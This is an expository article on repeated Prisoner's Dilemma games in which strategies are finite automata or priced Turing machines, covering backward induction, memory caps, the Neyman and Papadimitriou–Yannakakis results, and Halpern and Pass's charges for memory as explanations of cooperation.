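# Repeated cooperation when computation is costly: machine games, Nash equilibrium and AI agents

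## What does standard theory predict about repeated cooperation, and what is a machine game?

A repeated game is one that the same players play over and over, so each can base the next move on what has happened so far. Economists use repeated games to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate without a contract or a court. The usual analysis treats computation as free, so a player can follow any rule of behaviour, however complex. Machine games drop that assumption. Each player picks a program to play the repeated game, and the program's complexity may count against the player's score. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) is an early example, which took up Herbert Simon's call for models of how people decide as well as what they decide. The question of whether costly computation makes cooperation more likely applies to people and firms, and now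 also to AI agents, whose operators pay for the computation behind each move. The baseline for answering it is what the theory predicts when computation is free.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

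| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both players defect and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player would gain 2 points by defecting. Players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 each, which is less than they would earn by both cooperating.

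When players repeat this game, the single round is called the stage game, and a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every possible history. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^(2^n − 1) strategies for a game of n rounds, because a strategy must assign a move to each of the 2^n − 1 possible records of the opponent's earlier moves. Five rounds already give more than two billion strategies. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing out the number for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Standard theory lets players choose freely among all of these strategies.

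### When the players know the last round

If both players know that a game lasts 20 rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. In round 20, cooperating can't bring any later benefit, so both defect whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 19, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, presents it together with Reinhard Selten's 1978 chainstore paradox, in which a chain of shops cannot deter later rivals by fighting the early ones.

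Backward induction identifies the subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is the best available after every possible history, including histories that the plan itself would never produce. A Nash equilibrium requires each plan to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes, so some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Backward induction does not by itself rule out the possibility that such a threat could sustain cooperation for 20 rounds.

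In any Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), gives a short proof. Suppose that a player cooperates at least once in some Nash equilibrium, and consider the last round in which this happens. In every later round, both players defect and earn 1. The player who cooperated could have gained 1 or 2 points by defecting in that round, and then kept defecting to the end. However the opponent reacted, that player would still earn at least 1 in each later round. Switching to defection would therefore raise the player's total, so the original strategies were not a Nash equilibrium.

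In every Nash equilibrium of a game of known length, both players thus defect in every round, whether there are 20 rounds or 20 million. Their plans may still differ in what they prescribe after moves that never occur. In a single round, defection is the best reply to any move, but in a repeated game constant defection is not the best reply to every strategy. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection, a player who always defects earns 5 + 19 = 24 over 20 rounds, while one who cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last earns 57 + 5 = 62.

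The result also depends on a special feature of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stage game's equilibrium payoff of 1 is already the lowest that one player can force on another, so players cannot threaten anything worse. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example without this feature. They lower T to 4 and add a third action, E, which gives both players 1/2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. Mutual E is a second, worse equilibrium, so players can credibly threaten it as a punishment. They can now cooperate until the last three rounds and then defect, because anyone who defects earlier gains 1 point but then loses at least 1.5.

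Neyman contrasts the theorem with the experimental finding that real players achieve some cooperation instead of defecting in every round. Rubinstein and Osborne, who wrote the textbook together, disagree about how to interpret this finding. Rubinstein thinks that subjects who play 20 rounds mostly ignore the end until it is close, so an infinitely repeated game models their reasoning better. Osborne finds it uninteresting that their behaviour fits some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour would. He thinks the problem lies more with backward induction than with the finite horizon.

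### When there is no last round

Backward induction cannot start without a last round. Players then need a way to value an infinite stream of payoffs, and the usual one is discounting. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later, so payoffs v₁, v₂, v₃, … are worth v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + … in total. A patient player has a δ near 1. The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. If a game stops after each round with probability 0.1, otherwise perfectly patient players should treat it as an endless game with δ = 0.9.

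Rasmusen points out that a constant chance of stopping is very different from an uncertain end date before some fixed limit. With a constant chance, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round 500 as in round 1. With a fixed limit, that number shrinks as play goes on, and backward induction applies again because there is a last possible round.

The best-known way to sustain cooperation in an endless game is grim trigger: cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect forever. Suppose the opponent plays this strategy. Cooperating in every round is worth

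R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Defecting now brings T once. After that the opponent defects forever, the best reply is to defect as well, and the total comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting in a later round leads to the same comparison, so two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so a player does better by defecting.

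Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, at any δ, and there are many others between these two extremes. The folk theorem, which Rasmusen says is named for its hazy origins, describes them. Each player can secure 1 per round by always defecting, so no equilibrium gives anyone less than that. For any weighted average of the four payoff pairs in the table that gives both players more than 1, some Nash equilibrium yields average payoffs arbitrarily close to it if δ is close enough to 1. The players repeat a fixed cycle of moves that produces the right average, and both defect permanently after any departure from the cycle.

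Some of these equilibria are far from fair. In one, both players cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds the first defects while the second cooperates. The first player averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. Deviating would leave the second player with only 1 per round from then on, so a patient player accepts this. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that with so many outcomes the notion of equilibrium "lacks predictive power". They see the theory's value in the social norms that its strategies describe.

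The main alternative to discounting is the long-run average, which is the total payoff from the first N rounds divided by N, as N grows without limit. No finite number of rounds affects this average, so a player who uses it would rather have 0 for a million rounds and 2 ever after than 1 throughout. Against grim trigger, a player who defects gets 5 once but averages 1 in the long run, while cooperation averages 3, so cooperation is better without any condition on patience. The criterion suits players who care overwhelmingly about the long run. An opening phase of mutual defection, however long it lasts, doesn't lower the long-run average, but it always lowers the discounted payoff. Rubinstein uses the long-run average, and the textbook's analysis of machine games uses discounting.

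Standard theory therefore predicts no cooperation when the game has a known last round. Without one, patient players may cooperate always, sometimes or never, and the theory does not select among these outcomes. The claim that costly computation increases cooperation thus means something different in each case. In a game of known length, any equilibrium with some cooperation is an increase. In an endless game, full cooperation between patient players is already an equilibrium, so computation costs cannot add it. They could favour it by eliminating other equilibria, but they could also eliminate the cooperative ones.

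### Strategies as automata

A model that penalizes complex strategies needs a way to measure complexity. The most common approach describes a strategy as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton begins in a specified state. In each round it plays the action assigned to its current state, then moves to a next state determined by its current state and the opponent's move. The current state is its only record of the past. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) treats the automaton as an abstract description of a player's mental process, so no actual device need exist.

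Three strategies recur throughout the literature. Always defect needs one state, while grim trigger and tit for tat each need two. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 (start) | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
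| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

Tit for tat and grim trigger differ in one transition. When the machine is in its defecting state and the opponent cooperates, only tit for tat returns to cooperation. A player facing tit for tat can therefore defect, cooperate during the round of punishment, and then defect again, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That stream is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation, worth 3/(1 − δ), matches it only if δ is at least 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players therefore need more patience to sustain cooperation than two grim-trigger players, for whom a δ of 1/2 is enough.

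A machine needs more states to remember more. One that punishes each defection for three rounds and then forgives it needs at least four states. One that cooperates with a cooperator for 19 rounds and defects in the 20th needs 20, because it has to count rounds and can only keep the count in its state. Some strategies need infinitely many states, such as one that cooperates once, defects once, cooperates once, defects twice, cooperates once, defects three times, and so on.

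Neyman defines a strategy's complexity as the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. This equals the number of different strategies it can prescribe for the rest of the game, depending on what has happened so far. Grim trigger has a complexity of two because it continues as either grim trigger or unconditional defection.

When two automata play each other, their joint behaviour eventually repeats in a cycle because the number of state pairs is finite. If the machines have m₁ and m₂ states, the cycle is at most m₁ × m₂ rounds long. Two copies of tit for tat cooperate forever. If one of them starts in its defecting state, each machine's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5.

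Requiring players to use finite automata makes little difference to the infinitely repeated game. A finite machine can play a cycle of moves and defect permanently if the other player deviates, so the equilibria of the folk theorem remain, as Rubinstein notes. The predictions change only when large machines are unavailable or using them carries a penalty.

### Three ways to make computation costly

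In a machine game, the players choose their machines once, at the same time, before the first round. The machines then play the repeated game, and each player's utility depends on their payoffs and possibly on how complex their machine is. Theorists have modeled the cost of computation in three ways.

One way to limit computation is to let players use only automata with up to m states. States within the limit are free, so the cap reduces the set of strategies without changing the payoffs. In a 20-round game, a player with fewer than 20 states cannot wait until the last round to defect against a cooperator. Neyman shows that size limits, including much looser ones than this, can produce cooperation in games of known length.

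Another approach is to let players build machines of any size but deduct λ from their payoff per round for every state, whether or not the machine ever enters it. A player whose machine has c states and earns an average of U per round then maximises U − λc. Rubinstein studies the limiting case in which λ is infinitesimal. Players then have lexicographic preferences, meaning that they put the game payoff first and prefer fewer states only to break ties. Even a deduction this small matters for cooperation, because two cooperating grim-trigger players each incur it for a defecting state that they never use.

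The remaining option is to charge for any measure of complexity, such as states, running time, memory, program length or the use of random numbers. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass take this general approach, and in one of their examples they charge players for keeping memory between rounds. A cap on states and a fee per state are both special cases. A cap of m states is equivalent to charging nothing for up to m states and a prohibitive amount for more.

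Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but a machine game may have none if randomising costs extra. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a fixed choice costs 1 and a random one costs 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice earns at least as much as the random one and costs less, so neither player would randomise. But for any pair of fixed choices, at least one player would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

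The results therefore depend heavily on how a model measures complexity. Osborne and Rubinstein call counting states a naive approach, and they regard this sensitivity as desirable because different situations make different things difficult. That is reasonable for a theory of possible cases, but it makes it harder to predict what a particular kind of player will do, because the right measure has to come from facts about that player.

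### Running a strategy and finding one

All of these models penalize or limit running a strategy, but not searching for one. Rubinstein states that the model omits the costs of computing optimal rules. This omission is large because a player in a machine game must weigh payoff against complexity, a problem that Osborne and Rubinstein describe as in some sense more complicated than finding an optimal strategy in the ordinary repeated game. They place no limit on the player's ability to solve it.

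Halpern reports that Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that, given a game's full payoff table, it is NP-complete to decide whether the game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff. Most computer scientists take NP-completeness as strong evidence that no fast general method exists for solving a problem. In a repeated game, the full payoff table is enormous, with a row for each of the 2^(2^n − 1) strategies.

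The player in a machine game thus prefers a machine with fewer states, other things being equal, but has unlimited skill in choosing the machine. This combination can be realistic when a rule is chosen once and used many times. A head office, for example, may spend months drafting a one-page rule that its branches apply every day. The model fits worse where a player meets each opponent only briefly and working out what to do takes most of the effort.

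## Does a limit on memory allow cooperation when the last round is known?

In a game of known length, two grim triggers are not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting in the last round. An automaton can recognise that round only by counting up to it. If both players are limited to machines too small to count to the end, backward induction may fail at its first step.

### Machines too small to count

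A machine whose opponent keeps cooperating observes the same move in every round, so its next state depends only on its current one. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same loop of cooperative states for the rest of the game. A machine that first defects in round k must therefore pass through k different states, so one that first defects in the last round, N, needs at least N states.

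The table shows how this applies to a 20-round game against grim trigger. Grim trigger always defects after the player's first defection, so the totals are for a player who also defects from then on.

| First defection | States needed | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 60 |
| Round 20 | 20 | 62 |
| Round 19 | 19 | 60 |
| Round 18 | 18 | 58 |
| Round 10 | 10 | 42 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 24 |

Only defecting in round 20 earns more than 60 points. Suppose both players may use any machine with up to m states, where m is at least 2 and less than N. With fewer than N states, neither can wait until round N to defect. Defecting in round N−1 gains 2 points and then loses 2 in the last round, and defecting earlier loses more than it gains. Two grim triggers are therefore an equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also an equilibrium, so the cap allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.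 With a cap of one state, players can only always cooperate or always defect, and both defect.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses this case to explain that the induction fails because it relies on intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out. His payoffs set T at 4 instead of 5, so a player who defects in round N−1 gains only 1 point before losing 2.

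Tit for tat is less safe than grim trigger because it forgives. If N is even, a machine with N/2 states can cycle through them and defect only in the last one, so that it defects in rounds N/2 and N. Against tit for tat, each defection gains 2 points. The first also loses 3 points in the following round, when the machine cooperates and tit for tat defects, but no round remains to punish the second. Over 20 rounds, the machine needs only 10 states and scores 61 points instead of 60. Under these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if the cap is below N/2. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of university course slides, gives tit for tat as an equilibrium for every cap from 2 to N−1. That is correct if T is 4, since the two defections then gain 2 points in total and lose 3, but not if T is 5.

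Cooperation can also survive when only one player has a limit. Suppose one player in a 20-round game has at most 17 states and uses grim trigger. The other has at least 20 states, cooperates until round 20 and then defects, and answers any earlier defection with permanent defection. The stronger player earns 62, the most anyone can earn against grim trigger, and the weaker one earns 57. To improve on 57, the weaker player would have to defect for the first time in round 18, 19 or 20, but a 17-state machine can't count that far. The 5-point difference stays the same however long the game is, so in a long game both players average close to 3 per round.

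### Larger machines

Few real players are limited to fewer states than the game has rounds, since anyone who can keep a tally can count to 20. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds N is large enough and both players' caps lie between N^(1/k) and N^k, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, for example, the players average at least 2.9 per round even if each may use N^10 states, far more than they need to count to N. Neyman adds only the caps to the usual assumptions that players strictly maximise their payoffs and have complete information about the game.

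Two fixed machines cannot produce this result if both players may use at least N states. The standard proof for games of known length still applies, because N states are enough for a player to replace the last cooperative move with defection. Both machines are deterministic, so the player can work out every move in advance. A machine that lists moves, with one state per round, can play the same moves up to that point and then defect until the end.

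In Neyman's equilibrium, each player therefore chooses a machine at random. Neither player knows the other's moves beforehand, so a fixed list of moves is no longer enough. A machine has to respond to the opponent's moves, which takes many more states.

The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis sharpened the theorem in 1994. As Halpern reports, they showed that only one player needs to have fewer than 2^(cN) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)). If N is large enough, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff above 3 − ε. For ε = 0.1, c is about 1/132, so the bound is about 190 states for 1,000 rounds and about 6 × 10²² for 10,000 rounds. Grim trigger already sustains cooperation when the number of states is below N, so for this ε the theorem extends the simple case only in games longer than about 1,400 rounds, where the bound exceeds N.

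Later results extend the conclusion to other games and other payoffs. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) considers two-player games in general, where the length of the game and both players' caps are at least n. If one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially in n, then as n increases the equilibrium payoffs come to fill the whole range that the folk theorem describes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this range includes full cooperation, mutual defection and the lopsided arrangement in which one player averages 4 and the other 1.5. With such a limit on memory, a long game of known length therefore has the same variety of equilibria as an endless game, and it is just as hard to predict which one the players will reach. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) note in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* that Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson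 extended the cooperative result to Turing machines of limited size in 1986.

### How players use up each other's memory

The equilibrium works by giving each player something to memorise, which leaves too few states for counting to the end. *Rationality and Complexity* outlines Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's version:

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a sequence of d moves that serves as a "business card".
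2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards have produced.
3. The players cooperate for a number of rounds.
4. Each player then proves that it still remembers the cards by playing a sequence that combines the two. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the game ends.

If either player departs from this plan, the other defects for the rest of the game.

Without the correction in the second step, players would choose cards with more defections, which earn more, instead of random ones. The combined sequence in the fourth step has one move for each position on the cards, and that move depends on whether the two cards agree there. Both players produce the same sequence, so in each of these rounds they both cooperate or both defect, and neither exploits the other.

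A simplified example shows why a player does not gain by counting rounds instead. Suppose each card has 10 moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards. After the 20 opening rounds, the players go through ten cycles of 100 rounds, each with 90 rounds of cooperation and 10 of recitation. Their payoffs average 3 in the cooperative rounds and about 2 in the recitation, or 2.9 over the cycle. A machine must keep track of its position in the cycle and the opponent's card. If it uses 100 states for each possible card, it needs about 100,000 states, roughly 100 times the number of rounds. Suppose the cap allows only this many.

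A player who wants to defect near the end has to tell the tenth cycle from the other nine. For a single card this takes about 1,000 states instead of 100. The 900 extra states can only come from the parts of the machine that handle other cards, so the player has to abandon nine of those cards. The player gains at most about 2 points if the opponent has the chosen card. But if the opponent has one of the nine abandoned cards, the player fails the first recitation and faces defection for the remaining 900 rounds, losing about 1.9 points per round, or 1,700 in total. All the cards are equally likely, so on average the player loses far more than it gains. A full proof also has to rule out cleverer ways of reusing states.

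A higher cap requires longer cards, but each additional move doubles the number of possible cards, so players with a thousand times as many states need cards about 10 moves longer. The rounds spent exchanging and reciting the cards therefore grow only with the logarithm of the cap and remain a small share of a long game, which is why the caps can far exceed N. *Codification schemes and finite automata* (Urbano and Hernandez, 2006) uses coding theory, the study of efficient ways to represent messages, to improve the bounds on machine size in Neyman's 1998 paper.

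### Where the limit stops mattering

If the caps are exponential in N, the cards would have to take up a fixed share of the game, and with large enough caps the players could not make them long enough. Halpern reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that defection in every round is the only equilibrium once both players have at least 2^(N−1) states. Neyman similarly states that, in every game, caps above some exponential size do not affect the equilibrium payoffs. An automaton with a separate state for every possible record of the opponent's moves can carry out any strategy, so a cap that allows that many states does not rule out any strategy.

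Because b bits of memory can distinguish 2^b states, the threshold of 2^(N−1) states is only N−1 bits, about one for each round. In a 20-round game it is 524,288 states, or 19 bits, which is less memory than a computer uses to store three letters of plain text. Players who can write down all of their opponent's moves have enough memory to restore the standard prediction. Measured in bits, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition for an average above 2.9 is that one player has less than one bit for every 132 rounds.

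Most experiments with people are too short for the theorems about large N to apply. In a 20-round game, grim trigger sustains cooperation if both players have between 2 and 19 states, and only defection remains if both have at least 524,288. For limits between these values, cooperation would require players to randomise, and the theorems do not establish whether this can work in 20 rounds.

A large difference in memory between the players raises a separate problem, because the stronger player might learn to predict the weaker one. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. The paper shows that a machine gains no lasting advantage from being polynomially larger than its opponent, if both are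 large. The smaller player can choose a random sequence of n moves and repeat it forever. There are 2^n possible sequences, too many for the opponent to identify the right one unless its machine is exponentially larger. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that a machine of exponential size, with 2^n times a polynomial in n states, can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds.

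Ben-Porath's result matters for cooperation because the severity of a punishment depends on how low a player's payoff can be forced. Neyman uses the result to prove the theorems for general games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, constant defection is both the harshest punishment and the best defence against it. This strategy needs only one state, so a larger machine makes no difference to the punishment.

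### Does this explain why people cooperate?

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, think that it does not. They object that the equilibrium strategies are complex and need large automata, and they point out that people in experiments quite often cooperate throughout the game. People who cooperate from the first round are not exchanging random sequences of moves. The objection is convincing for large machines. It does not apply to the small case, where two-state machines are enough, but that case requires players who cannot count the rounds. Halpern and Pass prefer to have memory use reduce a player's payoff, which makes counting unattractive even to players who can do it.

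In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein criticise automaton models for achieving cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern, and argue that such a pattern will break down when there is noise, meaning that players sometimes make random errors. If each player in the example with 10-move cards makes the wrong move once in 1,000 rounds on average, the chance that both get through all 1,020 rounds without an error is about 13%, and a single error leads to permanent defection. Grim trigger is just as fragile, so much of this weakness comes from unforgiving punishment and not from the business cards. A forgiving strategy would tolerate errors better, but, like tit for tat, it could give a player with limited memory an opportunity to defect twice.

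Another weakness of the small case is that it relies on deterministic machines. Suppose a machine in a 20-round game with a cap of 19 states can toss a coin each round to decide whether to leave its first state. Once it leaves, it moves through its other states in order and defects in the last. It first defects in round 19 with probability 1/2 and in round 20 with probability 1/4, and otherwise never defects. Against grim trigger, it gains 2 points if it first defects in round 20 and nothing otherwise, an average of half a point. Two grim triggers are therefore no longer an equilibrium at this cap. Neyman tentatively suggests that the equilibrium for larger machines would survive if players could use randomising machines.

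Players can also cooperate when only one of them is an automaton. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Béal, 2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium outcome if the game is long and the machines are simple enough, even for some automata with more states than there are rounds.

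There is also some evidence that simple players can come to cooperate without anyone designing an equilibrium for them. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, by Ho, simulates a population of automata that play a finitely repeated game and evolve according to their success. The population often defected at first but came to cooperate. When Ho penalised automata for their size, cooperation broke down.

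## Does a charge for memory make tit for tat stable when the last round is known?

Under a cap on machine size, a player can either count the rounds with no loss of payoff or not count them at all. Most people can count to the last round of a game, but they may find it a nuisance. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, model this nuisance as a deduction from the player's payoff. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wants to defect only in the last round has to remember the round number. If the charge for that memory is at least as large as the gain from defecting, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat.

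### Turing machines with a price

Halpern and Pass introduce their framework with a guessing game for one player. The player receives a large random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. In practice, the computing needed for a very long number would cost more than the extra dollar, and most people would decline to answer.

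In the general framework, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine's input is the player's private information, plus random bits if the machine uses them, and its output is an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each combination of machine and input. This number can represent running time, memory, program length or the effort of giving up a familiar strategy. Unlike Rubinstein's count of states, which depends only on the machine, it can also depend on the input. For example, a primality test can take less time on a number divisible by 3 because it stops early.

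A player's utility depends on every player's private information, actions and complexity, so a player may want to be faster than an opponent as well as to save time.

Players compare machines by their average performance over all possible inputs. This matters in the guessing game because, for any particular number, some machine prints the right answer without computing anything, but no such machine is right for all numbers. As in the automaton models, running a machine reduces a player's payoff, but finding the best one does not. Halpern and Pass also assume that players know the charge for every machine, which they consider appropriate when players have enough experience with the game.

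### Why tit for tat can be stable

Their Prisoner's Dilemma has harsher penalties than the one used so far:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

The players know that the game lasts N rounds. A payoff in round m has weight δ^m, so the first round has weight δ. Halpern and Pass deduct a charge of at least α from a player's total payoff if the player's machine keeps memory between rounds, and they deduct nothing for a memoryless machine.

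Before each move, the machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit for tat can repeat that input and needs no memory. As an automaton, it needed two states because the state was the only record of what the opponent had done. Grim trigger does need memory here, because it has to remember a defection from many rounds ago. Two grim triggers are therefore not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to tit for tat, still earn 3 per round and save α.

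Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat. With memory, the best a player can do is cooperate until round N and then defect. This earns 5 instead of 3 in a round that no punishment can follow, a gain of 2δ^N. Defecting in an earlier round k gains 2δ^k, but tit for tat then defects in round k+1, where the player gets at most −3 instead of 3. The net loss is at least

6δ^(k+1) − 2δ^k = 2δ^k(3δ − 1),

which is positive if δ is above 1/3. Memory is therefore worth at most 2δ^N, and buying it does not pay if α ≥ 2δ^N.

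A memoryless machine cannot count rounds, but if it defects at random, its first defection may come in the last round, N. As long as both players cooperate, its input is the same in every round from the second onwards, so it must defect with the same probability in each of those rounds. Its first defection is then at least as likely to come in round N−1 as in round N, because it can first defect in round N only if it cooperates in round N−1.

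Let p be the probability that the first defection comes in round N. With that probability the player gains 2δ^N, and with at least the same probability the player loses 6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1) or more by defecting earlier. The expected gain is at most

p[2δ^N − (6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1))] = pδ^(N−1)(2 − 4δ),

which is negative if δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.9 and N = 20, for example, a lucky defection in round 20 gains 0.24, and one in round 19 loses 0.46.

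This step also needs N to be greater than 2. In a two-round game, the machine has no input in the first round and "cooperate" in the second, so it could recognise the last round without memory. Two tit-for-tat players are thus in equilibrium if

α ≥ 2δ^N, δ > 1/2 and N > 2.

The coin-tossing machine that upsets grim trigger under a cap of 19 states does not upset tit for tat here, because it would incur the charge α for its states. However, the argument relies partly on the severe payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, punishment in round N takes away only 2δ^N, slightly less than the 2δ^(N−1) gained by defecting in round N−1. A proof for those payoffs would have to include losses from defections before round N−1.

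### How large the charge has to be

The table gives 2δ^N, the smallest charge that is certain to deter a player from counting.

| Rounds (N) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

At δ = 0.9, cooperation over 20 rounds is worth about 23.7 in total, and a charge of about 1% of that is enough to make tit for tat stable. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) concludes that any positive charge for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium if the game is long enough. Tit for tat may not be an equilibrium in a short game with a small charge.

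The required charge falls as N grows because the player discounts the gain from the last round but not the charge for memory. If the charge applied only at the end of the game, the player would discount both equally, and the condition would be α ≥ 2 for a game of any length. The result therefore fits players who find counting tiresome from the start and care little about a distant payoff. It fits very patient players less well, as the last column of the table shows.

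Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because always defecting needs no memory and is the best reply to itself. The charge, like a cap on the number of states, therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Halpern and Pass add a version without discounting, in which the charge for memory grows without limit as N increases. A fixed charge per bit meets this condition, since counting to N takes about log₂N bits, but the total grows slowly. At 0.5 points per bit, the charge for a counter reaches the 2 points it can gain when the game has 16 rounds. At 0.1 points per bit, the game needs about a million rounds.

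Cooperation can also survive if only one player pays for memory. That player uses tit for tat, and the other does the same but defects in the last round. The charge has to be larger than when both players pay, because the player who pays could use a counter to defect in the last two rounds. This would gain 2δ^(N−1) + 2δ^N, which is about 0.51 at δ = 0.9 and N = 20, compared with 0.24 when both pay.

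Adding charges for running time or randomness leaves the equilibrium intact if machines as simple as tit for tat remain exempt. The exemption is essential because a player charged for unused punishment states can reduce its charge by dropping them, a problem that Muhammad and Joseph describe in Rubinstein's model. The result also depends on the form of the input. If a machine received the full record of past moves each round, as some AI agents do, it could work out the round number from the length of the record without remembering anything.

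### When randomising costs extra

When computation doesn't reduce a player's payoff, the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass use this game to show that a machine game can have no equilibrium. This happens when computing a random choice reduces a player's payoff more than computing a fixed one.

This result holds even without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later ones are not, and that the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A player can toss the coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, starting again after two tails. Each option is then equally likely, but there is no limit on how many tosses this may take. A machine that stops after at most T tosses can only produce probabilities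 that are multiples of 1/2^T, and 1/3 is not one of them. Exact randomisation therefore sometimes uses steps that are charged for, so a quick fixed choice is better. Approximate randomisation is free, but it makes some option very slightly more likely than another, and the opponent can exploit this with a fixed choice.

In this second case, a player who gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock still chooses so nearly uniformly that the opponent has almost nothing to gain by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass call this an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing. They also prove that an exact equilibrium exists when computation carries no charge, if the game has finitely many types and actions and its probabilities and payoffs are computable. In a shorter summary of *Algorithmic Rationality*, they extend this result to games that charge for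 computation, if the charge for a randomised strategy is only the weighted average of the charges for the fixed strategies it mixes.

A fee for randomising would not affect tit for tat, which never randomises. It would undo Neyman's equilibrium for large machines, in which each player draws a machine at random. A player is willing to do this only if all the machines in the draw earn the same on average, so even a small fee for the draw would make it better to pick one of them outright.

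### Can the right costs explain anything?

Halpern and Pass concede that their framework can explain almost any behaviour as rational. Given any strategies that a computer can carry out, a theorist can set the charge for computing every alternative so high that each player prefers the given strategy whatever the others do. Showing that a behaviour fits the framework therefore explains little about it.

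They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not optimal, because switching takes effort, so a model with such costs describes something real. They also emphasise that behaviour is restricted by particular costs, such as a charge for memory, which they regard as natural, and not by the framework itself.

This reply shows that some such costs exist, but not that a particular one is large enough to explain a particular result. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the explanation works only if people find it costly to remember the round number and cooperate in the last round for that reason. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this by showing some players a counter of the rounds remaining, like the counters that show competitive swimmers how many laps are left. If these players behaved differently from players without a counter, this would suggest that remembering the round number has a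 cognitive cost.

### Do people lose count?

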